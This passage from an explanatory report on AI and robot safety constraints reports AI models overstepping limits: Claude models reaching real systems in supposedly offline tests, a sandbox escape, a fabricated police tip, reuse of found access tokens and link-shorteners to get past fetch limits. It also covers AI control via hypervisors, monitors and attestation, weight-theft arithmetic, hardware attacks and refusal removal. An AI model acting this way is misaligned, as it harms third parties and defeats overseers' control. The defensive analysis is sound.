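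A robot that is walking fast or leaning far forward may already be unable to stop without falling. Ding and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Sun and others that trains a neural network to estimate, while the robot works, whether it could still reach a balanced standstill from its current state. If the estimate indicates that the robot is about to lose this ability, a fallback controller takes over and stops it.

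The network learns from examples to estimate what a reachability filter calculates. This is attractive because a humanoid has far too many joints for the full calculation, but the network's output is only a probability. If it misjudged one stop in 1,000 and the robot had to stop ten times an hour, it would fail about once every 100 hours, 10,000 times as often as performance level d allows. The network could make accidents rarer, but it wouldn't protect against an intruder who controlled the computer it ran on, because they could switch it off.

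### ISO 25785-1

The International Organization for Standardization is writing a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These robots may have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. The standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't cover a humanoid in a home or shop. A second part will deal with how companies integrate the robots into particular applications.

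ISS's *ISO/WD 25785-1* (2025) shows that the project had reached the working-draft stage by June 2025. A year later it was a committee draft, on which national standards bodies comment before a wider vote. No later stage appears to have been announced. European bodies plan to adopt the standard, and their adoption project began in January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. When the EU's machinery regulation starts to apply in January 2027, manufacturers will probably have to comply without the standard.

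The published scope covers hazards from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, but does not mention deliberate attacks. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found a similar imbalance, with most concentrating on physical safety and less work on cybersecurity and standards.

### Other machines that need power to be safe

Four-legged robots have a wider base than humanoids, but they can also collapse if they lose power mid-stride, and a two-wheeled balancing robot tips over. The problem is more serious for aircraft in flight, which are not safe until they land. A drone with several rotors drops as soon as they stop, so some drones carry a parachute. If a separate circuit can stop the rotors and release the parachute, the drone comes down slowly even when an intruder controls the flight computer, although the wind then determines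 where it lands.

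## Isolation, network limits and hardware checks around AI models

A language model in a data centre is easier to stop safely than a walking robot. With the power off, it computes nothing and its weights stay on a disk. The operator can also cut only the network, so that the model keeps running but can't reach anyone. However, customers lose the service when the model is stopped, which may be dangerous if a hospital has come to depend on it.

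Some data-centre measures keep a running model away from systems it shouldn't access, and others keep thieves from copying its weights. Some security proposals treat the model itself as a possible adversary, so they rely only on safeguards outside it.

### Guillotine's separate processors

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) gives the most detailed design of this kind. Guillotine is a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath other software and controls what that software can reach. Cloud companies use hypervisors to run several customers' systems on one machine.

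An ordinary hypervisor shares processor cores and caches with the software it supervises. Caches are small, fast memories that hold recently used data, and traces left there can reveal what the hypervisor has been doing. Guillotine therefore has two sets of cores, each with its own memory. Model cores run only the model's code, and hypervisor cores run only the hypervisor. No wire leads from a model core to the hypervisor's memory. A hypervisor core, however, can pause a model core, read and change its memory, or cut its power.

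To look up a document in a database, the model can't contact the network card, so it writes a request in a small area of shared memory and alerts a hypervisor core. The hypervisor reads the request, carries it out if the rules allow it, and puts the result in the same area. Requests to the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of a model's arithmetic take this route too. The hypervisor can log every request and result, and a filter limits how often the model can interrupt the hypervisor. The hypervisor cores can also stop the model cores from creating new executable code, which is meant to keep the model from reprogramming itself.

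This design comes close to Anderson's reference monitor. Every device request goes through the hypervisor because the model has no other path to a device, and the model can't tamper with the hypervisor's memory because no wires connect them. The hypervisor can also be small, since it doesn't have to divide one processor among many customers. Mickens and colleagues want its developers to prove it correct, as seL4's developers did with their kernel.

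Guillotine passes its observations to a detector, which decides when the model is misbehaving. The design treats the detector as a black box but has to trust it completely. If the detector is a language model, nobody can verify it. Guillotine would isolate the detector from the model but wouldn't improve its judgement.

### From extra logging to fire

When the detector raises an alarm, a separate control console can move the model to a stricter level of isolation.

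| Level | What happens to the model |
|---|---|
| Standard | It runs normally, with the hypervisor handling every request |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts its inputs or outputs, or logs more of them |
| Severed | It loses all inputs and outputs, but its cores stay on so that staff can examine them |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables |
| Decapitation | The system damages the cables, so somebody has to replace them by hand |
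| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment |

The hypervisor can tighten the isolation but never relax it. Seven administrators share control of the console. Five must agree to relax the isolation, and three are enough to tighten it. Someone would therefore have to win over five administrators to free the model or to prevent a shutdown, which any three can order. The weakness is that three mistaken or malicious administrators can stop the service and, as the rule is written, burn down the data centre.

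The console and the hypervisor cores also exchange regular signals. The system goes offline if either side stops receiving them, so a loose cable could take down the whole service. The watchdog timer in the Siemens robot cell works the same way.

Guillotine is a design, and Mickens and colleagues report no prototype or tests. Several of its components already exist, including verified hypervisors and devices that require a quorum of administrators. A chip maker would have to build the processor with separate model and hypervisor cores, and would need an incentive to do so, which Mickens and colleagues propose to create through regulation. Governments would require the riskiest models to run on such hardware and inspect it in person, and companies that complied might face less legal liability. A switch that disconnects a network cable is much simpler, and an operator could install one without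 waiting for the rest of the design.

In *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, Schneier (2025) said the basic idea is that many AI safety policies lack robust technical enforcement. One reader of his post, Clive Robinson, objected that any channel able to carry information can also carry hidden information. This limits what a hypervisor can do, because it can check that an answer goes to the right customer without detecting a message in it for somebody else. Only the severed isolation level and those above it close the channel, but they also make the model useless.

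### Tests that were supposed to be offline

In 2026, several models reached real systems during tests without having to defeat isolation as elaborate as Guillotine's. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' computers during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions described each exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

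Finding the cases took much more work than preventing them would have. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. A fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, which turned up no further cases as serious. By contrast, a short program that tried to reach an outside address before each exercise would probably have exposed the open connection.

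Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks partners to run hacking tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and to verify the isolation before every test. The sandbox may connect only to the service through which the model receives text and sends commands, and the access keys for that service stay outside the sandbox. Anthropic also asks partners to have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. In Anthropic's own tests, a classifier checks for escape attempts and blocks them before the command runs.

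A sealed network is not enough if the sandbox has a flaw. Anthropic cites OpenAI's disclosure that its models used an unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed sandbox during an evaluation. Models that can find such flaws make the case for putting the boundary in separate hardware stronger than it was when Mickens and colleagues published their design.

Other tests allowed internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that these actions affected real people and organisations. At the time, the institute enabled internet access in all its hacking tests, but it no longer does so as standard.

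On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It covers four kinds of less serious model behaviour: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data that required a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get round limits in the tool that fetches web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

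Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes several cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder, and the model used the page's form to send the police an invented tip. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. In another case, Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind the map.

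Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", which it defines as working around a restriction "instead of stopping" (quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Training and written instructions had failed to prevent the behaviour, and monitoring was slow. The false tip went out on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September.

The company then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, a decision that Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) also reported. It is also moving its internal agents to centrally managed infrastructure with stronger containment. Cutting the connection works whatever the model does, and it would have stopped the false tip even though nobody had foreseen it. However,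 it makes tests less realistic, since a test on saved copies of web pages reveals less about how a model behaves on live ones. The cut-off also applies only to evaluations, so it leaves the problem unsolved for customers' agents, which still need the web to do their work.

### How fast the weights can leave

Limits on outbound traffic also protect against theft, because weights are large. Copying a file of *S* bytes over a connection that carries *B* bits per second takes

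*t* = 8*S*/*B*

seconds. A model with 500 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, fills 1 TB. At 10 Gbit/s, an ordinary speed between servers, a thief needs 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At 10 Mbit/s, the same copy takes 800,000 seconds, or about nine days.

The limit gives the defenders time to notice a theft, though it doesn't prevent one. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools are designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying model activity, and to pause the activity if nobody resolves the alert in time. If a company took 30 minutes to respond to a theft, a thief with a 10 Gbit/s connection could have copied 2.25 TB by then, which is more than the whole model. With a 10 Mbit/s connection, the thief would have copied 2.25 GB, or about 0.2% of the model.

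The limit has to apply to the combined traffic on all routes. If each of 100 servers may send 10 Mbit/s, a thief who controls them all has 1 Gbit/s and needs just over two hours to copy the weights. A strict total is hard to reconcile with a busy service, though. A company that sends its customers a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, needs 32 Mbit/s for plain text alone. It can keep the limit low around the servers that store the weights and let only finished answers through a separate gateway, but the gateway is then where it has to watch for theft.

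When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary" limits on outbound bandwidth. It said that the size of the weights gives defenders an advantage and that it expected to lower the limits over time. By August 2026, Anthropic had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and had reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to the weights. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI also blocked internet connections unless someone had approved them. None of these accounts includes a transfer rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long it would take to steal the weights.

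A default block stops traffic to unapproved destinations but not a thief who can use an approved one, whereas a bandwidth limit slows traffic to every destination. Neither stops a patient thief, who could send 1 TB in 93 days at 1 Mbit/s, a rate perhaps too low to stand out. The Triton attackers, for example, kept their access to a petrochemical plant for at least two months after the first shutdown. The thief may also need less than the full file, because a copy stored at a quarter of the precision takes a quarter of the time to send and often works nearly as well.

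An insider may not need the network to steal a model's weights, since 1 TB fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. The defences against such theft are locked server rooms, disabled ports and a rule that nobody can access the weights alone. Anthropic's security standard of May 2025 included this two-person rule, but the standard was not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers.

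### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and others at the research organisation RAND, defines five levels of security against theft by the strongest attacker that each should usually stop. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, level 2 professionals who look for easy targets, level 3 criminal gangs and insiders, and level 4 the ordinary operations of leading state hacking units. Level 5 is meant to stop the few operations that the most capable states treat as a top priority. A level 3 attack might involve ten experts, several months and $1 million, while a level 5 attack might involve a thousand experts, several years and $1 billion.

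Mickens and colleagues summarise the scheme as follows. From level 2 upwards, the weights may exist only on servers, never on an employee's own device. At levels 4 and 5, the model must run inside confidential computing, which encrypts the weights even while the processor is using them. Nevo and others also call for physical limits on bandwidth and completely isolated networks at the highest level.

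Physical limits matter because an attacker can't change them through software. A network switch usually enforces a bandwidth cap through its settings, so an attacker who gains control of the switch can raise the cap. If the cable and transmitter can't carry more than 10 Mbit/s, no change in software will make them faster. Similarly, a robot's speed limit can be a line in a settings file or a current limit built into its motor circuit, and only the first can be changed through software. A software cap may be enough against level 2 attackers and many at level 3. It is unlikely to hold against a state that has months to move from one machine to the next, and in 2024 Nevo and others thought that no company could yet reach level 5.

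### Checking what is running

An attacker inside a data centre might also alter the weights in place or replace the software that runs them. Several checks can reveal this, and they differ in what they measure and whom they rely on.

| Check | What it covers | Who holds the secret key | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-integrity check | The file of weights | The developer, away from the servers | The program that loads the weights |
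| Secure boot | Each program that starts with the machine | The maker of the hardware or software | The machine itself, one stage at a time |
| Remote attestation | The software that actually started | The processor, whose maker vouches for it | Someone elsewhere, such as the owner of the weights |
| Confidential computing | Data in memory, which it encrypts | The processor | The same person, through attestation |

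A weight-integrity check uses a cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from the whole weight file. Changing one weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same hash. The developer signs the correct hash so that an attacker can't simply replace it. Before loading the model, the server calculates the hash of its own copy of the file and compares it with the signed one.

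Hashing 1 TB of model weights at 5 GB per second takes over three minutes, so a server does it when it loads the model, not before every answer, and later changes in memory can go unnoticed. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto showed with GPUHammer that a program could flip bits in an Nvidia graphics card's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. A single flipped bit lowered an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. Nvidia recommended switching on error correction, which repairs single flipped bits but slows the card somewhat. The attack made the model inaccurate but did not control its outputs. Removing a model's refusals this way would presumably take many well-chosen changes.

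Secure boot starts with a small, unchangeable program that the manufacturer builds into the chip. It checks the signature on the next program before running it, that program checks the one after, and so on up to the operating system. The machine does not start any program with an invalid signature.

For remote attestation, the machine also keeps a record of what it started. Before each program runs, the machine hashes it and combines the result with the record so far:

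*R*<sub>new</sub> = hash(*R*<sub>old</sub>, hash(program)).

Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so a malicious program that starts later can't erase its own entry. When somebody asks what is running, the processor signs the record with a secret key that never leaves the processor. The signature also covers a random number chosen by the person asking, so an attacker can't replay an answer from before the break-in.

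Suppose a developer runs its model on rented servers but doesn't want to trust the cloud company's administrators. It stores the encrypted weights there and keeps the decryption key on its own computer. When a server starts, it sends its signed record to the developer's computer. If the record matches the approved one, the developer's computer releases the key to that server's protected memory. An administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data. Nvidia has offered this protection on its data-centre GPUs since the H100 generation.

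Attestation can also prevent an administrator from starting the model without its classifier. If the approved record includes the classifier, a server that starts without it won't receive the key. To get around this, the attacker needs safety-engineering access, meaning control of the list of approved software. Attestation proves only that the approved software started. If an attacker exploits a flaw in that software after startup, the record stays correct and the server still passes.

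### A $50 board between processor and memory

Three attacks published in October 2025 showed how much hardware protections depend on who has physical access to the server. For Battering RAM, researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built a circuit board for about $50 that fits between the processor and a memory module. The board behaves normally while the machine starts and passes its checks, then redirects some memory traffic. This gave the researchers access to data that Intel's and AMD's processors were supposed to protect.

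In WireTap, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University only listened to the traffic. The processors they studied always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so an observer can recognise repeated values. With equipment costing less than $1,000, the team recovered the secret key that an Intel processor uses to sign its attestations. TEE.fail, from a largely overlapping team, extended the method to the newer DDR5 memory and to more recent protections from both companies. The researchers could then forge the attestations that Nvidia's confidential computing relies on.

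The forged attestation is the most serious result. An attacker with one processor's attestation key can make an ordinary computer somewhere else look like a protected server. A developer that trusts every genuine processor would send its decryption key to that computer, so opening one machine could expose weights that the machine never held. This is much harder if the developer accepts only processors listed as being in a known building.

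Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD planned no fix. Nvidia said physical controls could reduce the risk. The companies do repair flaws they consider in scope. In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, disclosed a flaw called StackWarp that an administrator could use to interfere with protected software on AMD processors. AMD had updates available at the time.

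The replies are fair for a laboratory that guards its own building, because a thief would have to break in first, but they are less satisfying for a customer who bought confidential computing to avoid trusting the building's owner. An amateur could afford the equipment, but the attack requires time alone with a server, which a state might get by recruiting a technician. At RAND's levels 4 and 5, confidential computing therefore has to be combined with tamper-resistant enclosures and inspections. Guillotine's design requires both, and its inspections cover added as well as altered hardware, so they should find a board like the one in Battering RAM.

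### Limits built into the chips

Other proposals would build a limit into the AI chip itself, so that it applies even in a building run by an adversary. Gabriel Kulp and others at RAND described two designs in 2024. With offline licensing, a chip performs a set amount of computation and then slows down or stops until it receives a new licence signed by its maker or a regulator. With a "fixed set", a chip communicates at full speed only with a small group of other chips chosen at the factory, so that nobody can combine thousands of chips into a cluster for training a large model.

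A milder proposal is for chips to prove roughly where they are. A trusted server sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a 10 ms round trip means the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem nearer without extracting its key. A bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025 would have required location checks on exported AI chips, and in December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software for verifying a chip's location. The licensing and fixed-set designs were proposals rather than products.

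Nvidia opposes compulsory controls. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that kill switches and back doors give hackers a single point to attack and would damage trust in American technology. Licensing does carry this risk, because somebody who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences, and somebody who blocked new licences could stop every chip that needed them, including those in hospitals. The argument is weaker against location checks, which don't require the ability to turn a chip off.

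A second difficulty is that the chip's owner may be the adversary and have unlimited physical access. The attacks of 2025 used cheap tools and a few machines, while a government could spend years on one chip. The limit would have to be built into the processor's circuits, and even then it might only make evasion slow and expensive. That could still be worthwhile if an evader had to repeat the work on each of 10,000 chips, but much less so if one extracted key unlocked them all.

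On-chip limits are also crude. A chip can count operations or measure its distance from a server, but it does the same kind of arithmetic whether a model is generating an explanation of photosynthesis or a plan for an attack. The limits can therefore restrict who trains or runs large models, and where, but not what the models output. They also wouldn't affect chips already sold.

### Once a copy is elsewhere

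Encrypted weights are useless to a thief who doesn't have the key. But a thief who gets a decrypted copy can run it without the developer's hypervisor, bandwidth limit, classifier or attestation checks. The developer can cut the cables to its own servers and revoke its keys, but neither step affects the stolen copy. The thief can also train away the model's refusals, as with any open-weight model.

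Once a model is stolen, only limits in the thief's own chips could still restrict its use. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Eight Nvidia H200 processors fit in a single server and together have about 1.1 TB of memory, just enough to hold the 1 TB model. A rule aimed at clusters of thousands of chips would not affect that server.

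## Dividing constraints among the places

A relay can enforce a limit on anything a simple circuit can measure, such as speed, force, position, or whether a cable is connected, even when an intruder controls every computer on the network. A language model can often tell a question about vaccines from one about weapons, which a relay can't do, but it relies on billions of weights that an attacker may be able to alter and that nobody can verify.

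A safeguard that judges what a sentence or a scene means needs a large trained model, varied inputs such as text and camera images, and retraining whenever people find new ways around it. An attacker can look for flaws in the model, falsify the inputs or take over the updates. A relay that opens when a wheel turns too fast gives an attacker fewer targets because it needs only one sensor and no updates.

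*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) divides robot safety into action safety (staying within physical limits), decision safety (doing what makes sense in the situation) and human-centred safety (respecting people's intentions and norms). Hardware can enforce much of action safety but very little of the other two. For example, a robot can hand a child a knife without exceeding any limit on speed or force. Checking only the text of instructions isn't enough either, because, as Feng and colleagues point out, an instruction without harmful language can still lead to a dangerous movement, and text filters don't check what the hardware can safely do.

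Sometimes a person can make the judgment in advance. For example, an operator who signs a robot's mission has already decided where the medicine should go, so a small, well-protected program only has to compare two names.

### Which places survive which kinds of access

In the table, "holds" means that an attacker with only that kind of access can't remove, bypass or deceive the constraint.

| Place | Input access | Host access | Weight possession | Safety-engineering access | Physical access |
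|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Unreliable: some prompts deceive the model | Fails: the attacker can prefill replies or load other weights | Fails: fine-tuning or abliteration removes refusals | Fails: the next model update can leave refusals out | Fails unless encryption protects the disk: the attacker can swap the model |
| Monitor on the same computer | Better: the attack also has to deceive the monitor | Fails: the attacker can stop the program | Fails: the attacker's copy runs without it | Fails: the attacker can loosen its settings | Fails: the attacker can start the computer from another disk |
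| Monitor on a separate computer | Better: the attack also has to deceive the monitor | Mostly holds if all output passes through it, but the attacker can disguise the output | Fails for a copy, but still guards the original | Fails: the attacker can loosen its settings | Fails: the attacker can run a cable round it |
| Safety PLC | Holds against words, but false sensor signals can deceive it | Holds if the host can't change its program or readings | Holds on its own machine: it doesn't use the model | Fails: a new program can ignore the sensors | Fails: the attacker can rewire its outputs |
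| Relay, fixed motor limit or missing cable | Holds against words, but a relay's sensor can be deceived | Holds: it has no link to the host | Holds on its own machine, but not for a copy elsewhere | Holds: it has no program or settings | Fails: the attacker can add a wire or a cable |

An attacker with physical access can defeat the constraints in every row, so even the best hardware limit needs a locked cabinet and regular inspection. Both are harder to provide for mobile robots than for servers. Zhu and colleagues write that robots too often have exposed network or USB ports, and a robot that drives around by itself carries those ports past many people.

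The entries for host access assume a clean separation, which the MiR100 and the plant attacked with Triton both lacked.

### One login for three layers

Putting constraints in several places should help, since an attacker has to defeat all of them. Suppose a system has three layers, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks get past all three. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that everyone recommends layers but nobody calculates how much protection each one adds. It emphasizes that the multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently.

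Now suppose that 5% of attackers obtain one login that disables all three layers. All of them get through, along with 0.1% of the rest:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095.

About 5.1% of attackers now succeed, 51 times as many as before. Improving the layers barely helps, because 5.0% of attackers would still get through even if each layer missed only 1% of attacks. Giving each layer its own login helps far more. If an attacker had an independent 5% chance of obtaining each login, a single layer would fail against 14.5% of attackers (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1), and all three would fail against 0.145³, or about 0.3%.

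Layers can also fail together without a stolen login, because an attack that deceives one may deceive the others. For two layers that miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the same attacks, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share that both miss as

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Two layers that each miss 10% let through 1% if ρ is 0, but 5.5% if ρ is 0.5.

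In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often safeguards for AI agents miss the same actions, using 560 actions that should be blocked. One safeguard was a list of 174 fixed text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. The pattern list missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the list and one of those judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Judges from different companies shared about as many misses as judges from the same company, so combining a judge with the pattern list helped more than combining it with another company's judge.

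A layer's own score is a poor guide to how much it adds to the other layers. Extending the pattern list cut its misses by a fifth, but the new patterns caught nothing that three judges together had missed. They matched only actions that the judges already found easy to catch.

Nobody was trying to evade the safeguards in these tests. Even so, the list of patterns missed 53% of the dangerous actions in one collection, which included subjects the patterns weren't designed for, such as cloud computing. An attacker who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them. The tests support combining different methods, but they don't show that the combination would withstand an attacker who has studied both.

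Alotaibi and Ahmed did use attackers who knew the defences. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a model from 2023, and tested each one. A classifier cut the success rate of their main attack from 74% to 3%, another safeguard cut it to 65%, and the other five had no measurable effect. Against a second attack, the classifier let through 19%. The complete system also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, well above the 60% estimated from separate tests. The model is too old for these percentages to be much of a guide to current products, but the results are a good reason to attack the assembled system before trusting it.

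### What layers have to keep separate

A designer can check whether two layers are independent by looking for anything whose loss would disable both. A shared server or administrator account is an obvious example, but an account in one layer that can reset the other layer's password is just as bad.

Products from one supplier may share a flaw. For example, four Unitree robot models shared encryption keys. Products from two suppliers may still contain the same component, so the designer has to check what is inside them. A shared update key is more dangerous than most shared flaws, because someone who steals it can replace the planner, the monitor and the safety controller's program with versions that look genuine. Each of the three needs its own key, which its owner keeps offline.

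Layers can also share a sensor, and then a single false reading gives all of them the wrong input. The robot's safety controller therefore needs a different kind of sensor from the planner's, such as an ultrasonic sensor or a pressure-sensitive bumper.

Full separation requires more equipment and staff, which a small company may not be able to afford. Such a company should start by separating the shared item that an attacker could most easily obtain, usually a password.

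### Constraints for the robot

A maximum speed can be built into the hardware. Suppose the warehouse robot's motors can't turn faster than 3,000 times a minute on its battery, and a 30:1 gearbox drives wheels 20 cm across. The wheels then turn at most 100 times a minute, so the robot can't exceed about 1.05 m/s on a level floor, whatever software it runs. A lower limit near people has to vary with the situation, so it belongs in the safety controller. The planner can choose any speed below both limits.

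The best place to enforce a keep-out zone depends on whether the zone changes. A kerb or gate can permanently keep the robot away from a staircase. Closing an aisle for an hour while people count stock requires a map and an estimate of the robot's position. The safety controller can store the map and use markers on the floor to find the robot's position. If it gets the position from the onboard computer instead, an attacker with host access can report a false one.

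The rule "Do not hand a knife to a child" would matter more for a household robot with an arm. To apply it, a safeguard has to recognise a knife, a child and the act of handing something over, which takes a trained model. The rule therefore belongs in the planner's training and in a guard that reads the plan, but an attacker with host access can remove both. The family can add cruder protection by locking the knives in a drawer. This works even if an attacker controls the software, unless the robot can break or unlock the drawer, but it also stops the robot from slicing an apple for an adult.

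Permitted missions fall between these cases, because a separate processor can check them if it has its own sensors. In Chepuri and Srivastava's design, each mission also names one robot and has an expiry time, so an attacker can't reuse an old mission or give it to a stronger robot. Riskier actions, such as disabling an interlock, can require signatures from several people.

### Constraints for the language model

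Publishing a model's weights changes where the developer can put each constraint.

| Constraint | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing help with weapons | Trained refusals, and a classifier on a separate machine that every answer passes through | Dangerous knowledge left out before release; trained refusals restrain only users who keep them |
| Limiting network access | A separate gateway that blocks everything except approved routes | Whoever runs the model decides |
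| Protecting the weights | Encryption, a physical limit on outgoing traffic, and a rule that nobody can access them alone | No longer possible; a signed hash lets users check that their copy is genuine |

For the hosted model, only the first constraint requires judgement about meaning. The network can block a destination regardless of what the model tries to send there, so hardware can do more of the enforcement, as in Guillotine's design. The three constraints also limit the damage if one of them fails. Someone who deceives the classifier gets some harmful answers but not the weights, and someone who breaks into the model's server still has to move the weights, a very large file, through a narrow connection.

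After publishing a model, the developer can't enforce any of these constraints. Tampering succeeded against all 21 models in TamperBench, so the developer should expect users to be able to remove refusals. Filtering the training data makes their removal less dangerous, but it doesn't help much when the user can supply the missing information or when the harmful skill is also a useful one. The developer's most dependable constraint is therefore not to publish a model that would be too dangerous without its refusals.

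A hospital that downloads a model for its own staff can put it behind its own classifier and gateway, which restores most of the protections in the hosted column against outsiders and ordinary users. These measures don't restrain the hospital itself or anyone else who downloads the model.

### Constraints without a tamper-resistant place

Several important constraints have no place that would withstand a determined attacker with the relevant access:

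- A developer can't make a downloaded model refuse harmful requests reliably.
- A robot can't reliably follow rules about meaning, such as respecting privacy or keeping knives from children, once an attacker controls the computer that interprets the scene.
- A humanoid can't guarantee a balanced stop when an intruder controls its walking software, which is the security side of the fail-passive gap.

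A second trained model, running on its own computer with its own cameras, could keep applying the robot's rules after an attacker breaks into the first computer. However, it would be expensive, and the attacker could still try to deceive it. The alternatives are to keep attackers out of the first computer, to build the robot without the dangerous ability, or to accept a cruder limit that also blocks some harmless uses.

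### Attackers who trigger stops

A safeguard that reliably stops a machine also gives attackers a way to stop it. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) tested this on four models controlling a simulated household robot. They inserted short warnings, such as "emergency stop", into the transcript of what the robot heard. An attacker could do the same by playing the warnings through a cheap hidden speaker, without access to the software.

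With the most effective phrases, one warning stopped the robot 38% to 74% of the time, depending on the model, and three different warnings stopped it 79% to 98% of the time. For three of the four models, repeating one warning three times was less effective than giving it once. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treated different warnings as independent evidence of an emergency, even though one speaker could have played them all. This is another case of the shared-sensor problem, but here it causes false stops.

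Instructing the models to distrust audio reduced the stops, but all four then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. In 88% of the attacked trials, one model also acknowledged the warnings instead of continuing its task. Steinberg and Gal therefore recommend solutions outside the prompt, such as verifying the speaker's voice before the text reaches the model, or hardware interlocks. They didn't test these.

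An interlock can be abused too, since anyone can stop a robot arm by putting a hand through its light curtain. But that person has to be physically present, whereas someone who compromised an online speech-recognition service could stop every robot that used it. It is reasonable to tolerate some false stops for the warehouse robot, because a false stop wastes time while a missed stop could kill somebody. The operator can limit the damage by recording what caused each stop and having staff investigate repeated ones.

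### Workers who bypass interlocks

People also disable safeguards that get in their way. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a survey of 839 people in Germany between 2020 and 2022, most of them workplace safety specialists. On average, they estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10%. The most common occasion was troubleshooting, which 63% mentioned. Half knew of a case where a superior was aware that a safeguard had been defeated, and 21% had seen a manufacturer's own staff defeat one. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) puts the resulting injuries at about 10,000 a year.

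The percentages are estimates from volunteers, so they are only a rough guide. A safety function at performance level e has less than a 2% chance of failing dangerously over 20 years of continuous running. If the survey is even roughly right, an interlock is much more likely to stop working because a worker has bypassed it, for example with tape, than because it has failed.

Stronger locks alone could make this worse by giving workers more reason to get around them. DGUV explains that workers have an incentive to defeat a safeguard when the machine has no safe mode for a task. A technician who needs to watch a mechanism move could instead use a mode that lets the machine move slowly with the guard open, but only while they hold down a switch. In the survey, 45% said people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as interlocked doors, but only 15% said so of devices such as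 light curtains, which interfere less with work.

The most popular remedy in the survey was "intelligent" safeguards, such as cameras that can tell people from machinery. These would cause fewer unnecessary stops, but they need complex software, which gives attackers more to exploit. Users put similar pressure on chatbot classifiers. A microbiologist who keeps getting refusals may switch to a downloaded model that has no classifier.

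### Limits that are hard to change

A limit that an attacker can't change may also be hard for its owner to correct. If the warehouse moves to a larger building, the robot's gearbox may make it too slow. If the original limit was too high, a software update can't lower the gearbox's limit. A sensible compromise is to fix only the outer limit in hardware and let software set stricter limits within it. An attacker who removes the stricter limits still can't exceed the outer one.

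Signed missions are easier to change, but the robot has to wait if nobody is available to sign a new one. Chepuri and Srivastava propose approving a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, returning to a safe position or calling for help, so that the robot can still act while it waits.

Owners may also lose the freedom to modify what they have bought. A robot that runs only software signed by its manufacturer is harder to hijack, but its owner can't fix a flaw that the manufacturer ignores, or keep the robot working after the manufacturer closes. It is also harder for researchers to look for flaws. When the attacker is an outsider, the manufacturer can avoid many of these problems by giving the owner the signing key, or by locking only the small safety controller and leaving the rest of the robot open.

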